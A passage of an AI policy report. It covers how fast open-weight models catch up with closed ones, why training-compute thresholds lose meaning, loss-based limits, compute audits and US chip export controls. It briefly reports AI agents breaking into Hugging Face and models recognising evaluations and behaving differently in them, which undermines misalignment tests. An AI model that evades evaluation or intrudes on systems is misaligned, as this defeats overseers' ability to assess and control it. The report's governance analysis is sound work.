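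In month 0, anyone who wants this ability has to go through the provider. The provider can limit it to trusted customers, check each request and close accounts, though records of such monitoring show that it has gaps. A criminal might make some use of the ability through a false account, but could lose access at any time.

By month 4, the best open-weight model can probably do the simpler versions of the task. Its files are free to download, but running it requires a server with several data-centre chips. Governments, companies, well-funded criminal groups and anyone willing to rent such a server can therefore use it unmonitored. Hobbyists can use it through a hosting company, which may or may not check what they do.

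By month 7, open models can also carry out longer, multi-step attacks about as well as the hosted model could at the start. The hardware requirements are much the same, so the number of users has grown mainly because more people have learned to set the model up. Running costs are modest. At the advertised prices AISI used, a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models.

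By month 12, a smaller model with roughly the same ability can run on a gaming computer. One person can then use it at home without an account, a rental bill or an internet connection, so no provider or cloud company has a record of its use.

These dates are less certain than they look, because all of the measurements show how long open models took to match closed models in the past. They don't establish when open models will match today's closed models, and a sudden advance like the one in April could take longer to copy.

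### What defenders can do with the time

By month 12, the hosted models have also had another year of development. The most powerful models remain monitored, even though each capability eventually becomes available without monitoring. Defenders with access to these models can prepare for attacks that outsiders can't yet carry out, which is why AISI regards the lag as preparation time.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by first giving Mythos Preview only to a selected group of them. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. That is a substantial result, even though it comes from the company that ran the programme. The defenders would not have had this head start if Anthropic had published the weights in April.

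But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model identified the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attack could steal passwords from someone who merely opened a web page.

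The useful preparation time is the lag minus the time it takes to find a flaw, fix it and distribute the fix. Say defenders find a flaw in month 2, the vendor publishes a fix in month 3, and a hospital installs it in month 6. If an open model gains the ability to exploit the flaw in month 4, the hospital is exposed for two months, and attackers can already use the published fix to locate the flaw. Updating a month sooner would shorten that exposure as much as a lag one month longer.

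Defenders can also use open models. Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents broke into in July, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. Both have a point, but Papadatos's matters more for organisations that are slow to update, which are also the ones that most need time.

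Defences also take longer to prepare in some fields than in others. A software company can repair a flaw in weeks, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and give to people. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the finding is evidence of weak safeguards rather than of an ability to help make weapons. If open models do gain that ability, a six-month lag would leave defenders time to finish very little.

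### Could the lag widen?

*How far behind are open models?* argues that the gap between downloadable and monitored models was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest browser attacks fit a pattern in which downloadable models copy routine abilities quickly and difficult ones slowly.

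Other findings suggest that the lag is shrinking. AISI's own estimates of it fell between 2025 and 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning with a closed model. They calculate that open models caught up with that first model in about half the time it took in the previous era, with the lag falling from 8.5 months in the second era to 4.8 in the third. But three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model opens each era. Cloutier and colleagues also prefer a closed model for their daily work, even though the open model Kimi K3 outscored it on their tests.

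Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can usually complete, measured in human working time. It finds that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Two fitted curves are weak support for that projection, and Mozilla campaigns for open software. The evidence doesn't settle whether the lag is growing or shrinking, so a plan that depends on a longer lag would be risky.

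The lag also depends on whether developers keep publishing their weights, and some have become more selective. Epoch's data list two 2026 models, Meta's Muse Spark and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, as available only through an API, although both companies had become known in this field for their open models. Amazon's release of Ergo is a counterexample. If the leading Chinese developers also became more selective, the lag could grow quickly even if their ability to build models stayed the same. Governments could in principle forbid new releases, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would also not affect models that people had already downloaded.

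Businesses have more reason to use Chinese open models than they did in early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that earn Anthropic its revenue. Axios reported that K3 also cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and finished above it in a general text ranking. Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's API had handled at the end of March. That total isn't broken down by the models' or customers' countries, so it doesn't measure how much American companies use Chinese models.

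Most of this use is presumably ordinary work that no overseer needs to watch, but it helps pay for the hosting services and tools that make open models easy for anyone to run.

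## Compute measurements: how training thresholds lose their meaning

A training compute threshold classifies models by how much compute was used to train them, which is useful only while dangerous capabilities require a lot of it. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and developers now add much of a model's ability in ways that a FLOP count barely captures. A regulator can therefore have an accurate count for every model and still misjudge which ones are dangerous.

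### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers can't measure algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it by comparing models from different years. They estimate how capable each model is and how much compute its training took, then attribute to better methods any improvement that the extra compute can't explain.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this in two steps. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, by much the same logic as CAISI's exam method, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. They then related ability to training compute:

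C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is the model's ability, F is its training compute in FLOP, k is how much ability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed groups of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same data and methods, so that only the compute varied. They found three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series. On average, ten times as much compute raised a model's ability by about 0.39 points.

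Among the best models, b rose by about 0.30 points a year. By the same equation, a sixfold increase in compute would have raised ability by about as much. So the compute needed to reach a given ability fell roughly sixfold each year.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The fall is 4× a year when k is estimated from the Llama 2 models alone and 20× when it is estimated from Llama 3.1. The full range is 1× (no progress) to 50×. Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for a rate meant to apply to the whole industry.

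### From 3× a year to 60×

The older standard figure, 3×, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated it using models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it predates reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

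MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development. Its analyst picked a level of ability, listed each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through the list. Repeating this for many levels gave a median fall in the compute needed of 16× a year, and a subjectively weighted average of about 60×. For the following year, the analyst forecast a fall of about 20×, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2× and 200×.

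MIRI's figures are higher partly because they include post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pretraining) and partly because they measure how fast followers catch up. Unlike the first company to reach a capability, a follower knows that the capability is possible, may have read how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs.

A critic objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Many researchers believe their developers made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so later developers could match them with much less. MIRI's analyst repeated the calculation without the two models and still got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still distrusted the method because the rates for single levels of ability ranged from about 2× to about 30,000× a year.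 That complaint is fair, but the critic's own forecast for one level of ability was a fall of about 13× within a year, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested.

Catch-up is the right measure for a threshold, because a threshold fails once anyone can build the model it was meant to cover with less compute than the threshold, by whatever method. Still, the MIRI figures probably overstate the rate. Developers tune newer models more heavily for benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which training compute doesn't include. The true rate is more likely to be between 6× and 16× than at either extreme.

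### What the rates do to a threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes 1/log10(g) years to fall tenfold. The last column of this table follows a capability that needed exactly 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when the EU settled on that threshold.

| Estimate | Fall per year (g) | Time for a tenfold fall | FLOP needed three years later |
|---|---|---|---|
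| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 0.8 years | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 0.6 years | 4.6 × 10^19 |

Such a run once needed 5,300 A100 chips for ten weeks. With efficiency improving 3× a year, about 200 would now be enough. At 6× a year, the developer would need only about 25, few enough to escape notice without spreading the run over many sites.

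At the highest estimate, 60× a year, a single A100 could now train that model in less than two days (bottom row). No developer is known to have come close to that, so the 60× rate can't have held for three years across all capabilities. It may apply to the first months after a capability appears, when followers have the most to copy.

It is reasonable to plan for the compute needed for a given capability to fall about tenfold a year. California's yearly review of its definitions could in principle keep up, but the legislature would have to pass any change. If that took two years, the compute needed could fall a hundredfold in the meantime.

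### Frontier models trained below 10^26 FLOP

The clearest evidence that training thresholds have already lost meaning came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, including some that set performance records. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and called training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

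Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that many of the models had used far less than 10^26 and that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the disclosure. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports his clarification that the totals include post-training, so the low figures don't come from leaving out the later stages.

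New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold as California's law, so most of a leading developer's releases for the year fell below both. One reply to backslashN's post suggested that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26. If so, California's law still applies to Anthropic as a company, because training one such model makes it a frontier developer. But Anthropic's duty to report on each new frontier model wouldn't cover its smaller models. A rival whose models matched those smaller ones and never crossed 10^26 would have no duties under the law.

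Kaplan expects this to become easier. As AI research gets more productive, a developer that didn't limit its own pace might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one training run, according to 机器之心's account. Kaplan thinks compute would still be perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need huge amounts of it for experiments and for generating training data. A threshold for single training runs doesn't measure the compute used for these purposes.

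The disclosure also matters for estimates of algorithmic progress, which rely on outsiders' guesses about compute. If those guesses were increasingly too high for recent models, researchers have credited compute with gains that came from better methods, and algorithmic progress has been faster than they calculated.

Anthropic has called since June for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The company has something to gain, because the change would bring some competitors under rules that Anthropic probably has to follow already, but it may also be right. Still, lawmakers can't tell from "below 10^26" how low the threshold would have to be, and by the arithmetic above, even a well-chosen number would have to be lowered again in about a year.

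### More models above 10^25 than a regulator can examine

A fixed threshold can also apply to too many models. In April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 FLOP and two had used more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how those numbers would grow by the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
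| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They started with the world's total AI compute, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go into training models released in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into those released in the following two years. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023, when each tenfold size range got roughly ten times as much compute in total as the range below it. Finally, they counted the models above each threshold.

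Kumar and Manning caution that these are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. For instance, some Chinese models may never reach the European market, and companies that modify another developer's model might also come under the rules. Their database includes only notable models, so the count is too low. Kaplan's disclosure suggests an error in the other direction, at least for 10^26, since developers who can reach the frontier more cheaply may put less of their compute into single enormous runs.

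Even the bottom of the range is a lot of work for an office that has to read the paperwork on every model and investigate the worrying ones. By late 2028, many of the models above 10^25 FLOP will also be unremarkable compared with the best available. That won't make them harmless, because if methods keep improving, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will be much more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2023.

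Whether a threshold is too low depends on its purpose. One regulator may want to watch only the most advanced models, while another worries about a specific ability, such as help with making a virus. The same threshold can't serve both for long, because the first regulator should raise it as training runs grow and the second should lower it as training a model with that ability takes less compute.

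### Reinforcement learning, borrowed compute and inference

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pretraining took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. In an essay written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI explained why that share has changed and why simply updating the threshold won't be enough.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. California's law explicitly counts this compute. But it counts every FLOP equally, and FLOP used for reinforcement learning can add much more capability than the same number used for further pretraining. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and needed less than 10% more compute, by Epoch AI's best guess. It scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, partly because it also did more computing for each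 answer. A developer with a model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP could use 10% more compute for reinforcement learning, make the model much more capable, and stay just below 10^26.

This bargain may not last. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, so it could soon make up most of the total. A count would then include most of the compute, but a regulator still couldn't tell from the total how capable the model was, because two developers could reach the same figure with very different mixes of reasoning training and other training.

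A count can also miss compute that went into other models. In distillation, the student's FLOP total usually leaves out the teacher's training, although the teacher supplied much of the student's ability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The count also leaves out compute that went into reward models, which supply the scores for reinforcement learning. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, but President Biden's executive order did not.

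As Ansari pointed out, longer inference adds capability without adding to the training total. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes models that improve only up to the amount of computing per task they had in training from models that keep improving far beyond it. The second kind is newer and makes dangerous capabilities harder to test for. If an evaluator spends $100 of computing on a task and a model of this kind fails, the evaluator still doesn't know what a government could get from the model for $100,000.

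Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best models' scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning came into wide use. Part of that gain comes from computing done when a model is used instead of when it is trained. This makes training thresholds less informative, but it also means that some capabilities remain expensive to use. A person who has the weights but few chips won't get the performance that a company with a data centre gets from the same model.

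### The threshold as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Heim and Koessler think a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Epoch AI lists the practical advantages of using compute: a company decides roughly how much to use before training starts, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figures are comparable between companies. A capability test lacks the first advantage because it can't be run until there is a model to test.

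They can also point out that better methods also benefit whoever has the most compute. If every developer becomes six times as efficient, the one with the most chips still trains the strongest model. Its advantage may even grow. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A developer with only enough chips for the smaller run gets only the smaller gain.

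This is a good argument for expecting the most advanced capabilities to appear first at companies with a lot of compute, but a weaker one for limiting the compute in each training run. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods supplied a little over half of the yearly improvement in the best models, and *My picture of the present in AI* puts the share at perhaps 60% to 80%. Companies use much of their compute on experiments to find those methods, and these experiments don't count towards the training compute of any released model.

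For a first filter, missing the models it is meant to find is worse than flagging some harmless ones, because the next stage will clear those. A 10^26 threshold that misses most of a leading company's models therefore makes the more serious error. The EU's lower threshold is probably still adequate for now, though it produces a longer list of models to review.

The defence works better for a filter on companies. Total compute or research spending would pick out the same few large developers whether they put it all into one run or a thousand experiments. California's law already filters companies this way for its heavier duties, which apply only to those with revenue above a set limit, but a company must first use more than 10^26 operations in a single run.

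### Would a compute cap slow the search for better methods?

A government might hope to slow algorithmic progress itself by limiting how much compute researchers can use. Peter Barnett tested that idea in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He estimated how much compute researchers had needed to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, then examined which would have been possible under a cap.

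About half of the innovations could have been developed even under very strict caps, such as limiting a project to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, these caps would have blocked the other half, and among the innovations that took substantial resources, the compute needed had been doubling every year.

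The study probably makes caps look weaker than they are. Researchers may be able to invent a technique on eight chips, but if it helps mainly in large runs, as in Davidson's example, they need a large run to find out how valuable it is. On the other hand, the list covers only pretraining and two models.

This result is a problem for plans that would control large clusters but not ideas. In backslashN's account, a proposal called Plan A would let researchers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster big enough to use them. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that smaller clusters could use them than the planners thought. Another commenter concluded that a covert project would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause could not last as long.

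### A moving threshold, or a test of the model

One proposed repair is to tie the threshold to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the record would capture 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which would be a manageable number.

The record in the 2023 data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the rule would have covered models above 5 × 10^24. If a company then trained a model with ten times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^25 and all the models below Gemini Ultra would drop out, although they would be no less dangerous than before. A smaller developer couldn't be sure whether its model would be covered, because a competitor could move the threshold during training. The rule would solve the problem of the regulator's workload, but because it still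 counts FLOP, it would miss efficient models at the frontier even more easily than a fixed threshold would.

Testing capability directly would address the problem with training thresholds because it would register gains from better methods, reinforcement learning and distillation. Kaplan thinks such tests are also fairly hard to cheat, because a developer who wants a low score has to make the product worse or lie about it. The main weakness is that results depend on how much inference the evaluator uses. Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

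A test at public release also comes too late to cover a model's earlier internal use. In November, Anthropic's strongest model was one that it used only internally. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, California's reviewers will also have to consider whether a developer can determine its legal status before training, whether the rule is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Those criteria favour a compute count over a test score. A sensible compromise would be to keep a compute threshold, set it low, and use quick tests to exempt harmless models from further duties, although more developers would then have to run tests that find nothing.

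### Pretraining loss as a limit

In November, OpenAI proposed a different measure: loss, which pretraining is meant to reduce. Loss expresses how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, so lower is better, and perplexity is another way of writing the same quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures and suggested that developers agree on common limits on loss, which they would not cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

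Loss has an advantage over FLOP. If researchers achieve the same pretraining result with a tenth of the compute, the model falls below a compute threshold but its loss stays the same. Loss also gives an early warning, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, calculated that OpenAI's loss on a fixed sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, and 机器之心 gives 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the recent rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 after about four, so developers who wanted a limit in that range would have to agree on it almost at once.

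In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the proposal but objected to basing a limit on loss, which does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures in this table come from 机器之心's account, and the capability score is Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
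| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was clearly more capable.

Developers could also make their loss look worse with almost no harm to their business, since customers don't pay for low loss itself. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity, the worst possible result, but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones, and some changes to training have legitimate reasons. Loss is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does,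 which lowers its loss per token. Auditors could fix this by measuring every model's loss per character on the same text.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards very intensive reinforcement learning on small models, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic ran an automated test for misaligned behaviour on four recent models. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than it looks because Fable 5.2 was also the best at detecting that it was being tested.

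Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms but still favour a limit, because it would gain time and the companies could improve it later. They worry most that researchers would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without the limit. Pretraining loss looks useful as one of several early-warning measures, but too easy to get around as the only limit.

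### Audited disclosure of compute use

The remaining fix is to look at everything a company does with its chips, which would capture the experiments and data generation that a count for one training run leaves out. Anthropic has published a first version in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how the company divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators verify such figures.

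Someone has to decide what each use of compute is for. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling their work. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research pass as something else. This makes sense for setting a limit, but it gives companies a reason to dispute every category, and auditors would need enough expertise to respond.

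California may try this soon. *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving labs could devote to AI that improves itself. The labs would have to file monthly safety reports and have them independently verified, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Quarterly adjustments suit the pace of algorithmic progress much better than a number written into a statute.

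A cap on the share of computing used for research on self-improving AI doesn't limit the total, though, so a lab that doubles its chips can double that research without breaking the rule. Efficiency gains also won't show up in the auditors' figures. If methods improve sixfold in a year, the same amount of computing does six times as much. The bill covers only five labs, so a sixth company that needed little compute to catch up would have no auditors.

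## Chip enforcement records: whether AI hardware can still be located and controlled

Limits on compute use and audits of it work only if the overseer knows who has the chips. The United States has the fullest record of trying to control who has them. In October 2022 it began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has revised the rules every year since. Some revisions closed loopholes, and others loosened rules that the government or industry found too burdensome.

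### Gaps and patches, 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has expanded the chip rules "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The last column of this table applies the distinction between bypass and relaxation to the main steps.

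| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips going to China | New control |
| October 2023 | More products and more countries covered | Answers bypass |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory and more chip-making equipment covered | Answers bypass |
| January 2025 | More customer checks by chip manufacturers; worldwide licensing | Answers bypass |
| May 2025 | Government stops enforcing worldwide licensing | Relaxation |
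| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on affiliates of listed companies | Relaxation |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for some chips going to China | Relaxation |
| May 2026 | Notice on overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms | Answers bypass |
| November 2026 | Licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms, and for five more countries | Answers bypass |

The first gap was that buyers in third countries could pass chips on to China. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to more countries where it saw a risk of this, according to Hogan Lovells' *US intensifies export control restrictions on semiconductor and supercomputing activities*. BIS also began to consider a buyer's ultimate parent company as well as its address, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence too. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI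 chips depend on, to the controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* interpreted this as an attempt to close loopholes in advance.

In January 2025, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the "Diffusion Rule") extended licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights of some closed models. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) complained that the rule imposed country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products". In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

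This relaxation created a new gap, apparently by accident. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) explains that the Diffusion Rule had moved some existing licence requirements to a different part of the regulations. Once the government stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it, sellers began to ask whether the older licence requirement for sales to Chinese-owned subsidiaries had lapsed. In late May 2026, an anonymous memo claiming that it had lapsed alarmed the White House and Congress. On 31 May, BIS published a notice confirming that these sales needed a licence, and it maintains that they always had. Other officials disagreed about whether their own policy had left a gap for about a year and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips.

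The other two relaxations were deliberate. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended for one year a rule that extended restrictions to affiliates of companies on its lists. Then BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal for applications to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The change covered Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell, along with equivalent and weaker chips.

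Under the new policy, shipments to China of any one product, including the H200, could not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States, according to the Federal Register. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. By December, however, Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

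### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that rents chips in a foreign data centre can use them without importing anything. According to BIS (2026), the November 2026 rule is meant to stop companies from avoiding the controls this way. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres networked to work as a unit count as one data centre.

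The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, so the limit equals roughly 2,400 of these chips. At their rated speed, they could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about five months. The rule leaves Chinese customers a useful amount of compute, which will become more useful each year as compute needs fall.

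The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because Commerce sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). US-headquartered companies are exempt from this requirement if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit on remote access exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Commerce can impose import restrictions or further licence rules on countries that tolerate evasion.

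Closing the rental gap took just over four years from the first controls. The H200 conditions already required checks on remote users, so officials had seen the problem earlier. Customs records show where a chip went, but to enforce the new rule, a regulator also has to know who owns the buyer and who rents the chip once it is installed. Data-centre companies outside the United States hold much of that information, and the rule relies on them to investigate their own customers.

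### What court cases and estimates show about smuggling

Closing legal gaps doesn't stop people who are willing to break the law. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally transferring $2.5 billion worth of servers and advanced AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. These are charges, not convictions, but there is now little dispute that smuggling happens. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

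The scale of smuggling is much less certain. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Together, these chips have as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. The piece is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, who explains how researchers make such estimates.

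Indictments and investigative journalists have exposed more than ten schemes to smuggle AI chips, and the chips in those schemes give a minimum for the total number smuggled. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started with these cases and then built statistical models to estimate the total, including undetected smuggling.

The estimated total depends heavily on the share of smuggling that goes undetected. Suppose the known schemes moved 100,000 chips. If half of all smuggling goes undetected, the total is 200,000, but if 90% does, it is a million. Feldgoise used the same two percentages to explain why the estimates are so uncertain. Nobody can observe the undetected share directly, so any model has to rely on an assumption about it.

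Chip prices allow a rough check of the estimate for China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that smugglers sent more than 8,000 chips, worth $300 million, to Russia over six months, or about $37,000 per chip. At this price, the $2.5 billion in the March indictment would correspond to about 67,000 chips, or 15% of the estimate. The real number is probably lower because servers contain other expensive parts, and the indictment may not cover the same two years as the estimate. Still, if one alleged scheme was close to that size, a total in the hundreds of thousands is plausible.

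The 450,000 chips are also enough to matter for training. Even if none were faster than an A100, together they could perform 10^26 operations in a little over eight days at their rated speed. No single developer is known to have them all, so this overstates what any one company could do.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes a grey market "growing faster than the regulatory apparatus designed to contain it". That may be right, but a single total for two years can't establish a growth rate. A rise in prosecutions wouldn't show this either, just as a rise in banned accounts doesn't show that misuse of AI services is growing.

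BIS looks for diverted chips with trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* cited a Reuters report that US authorities had also hidden tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. But factories outside the United States make most of the chips, which may pass through several companies before they reach a user. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS's very limited resources have made a crackdown almost impossible. Feldgoise thinks stopping all smuggling was never realistic and would judge enforcement by whether it disrupts the large smuggling rings.

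### Checking a chip's location by signal timing

Most of the methods above look for suspicious sales or shipments. Location verification would check on the chip itself after delivery. In the version that researchers favour, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km a second) and t is the time for the round trip. Suppose an exporter has declared that a chip is in Singapore. If the chip answers a server there within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away and can't be in China. A round trip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

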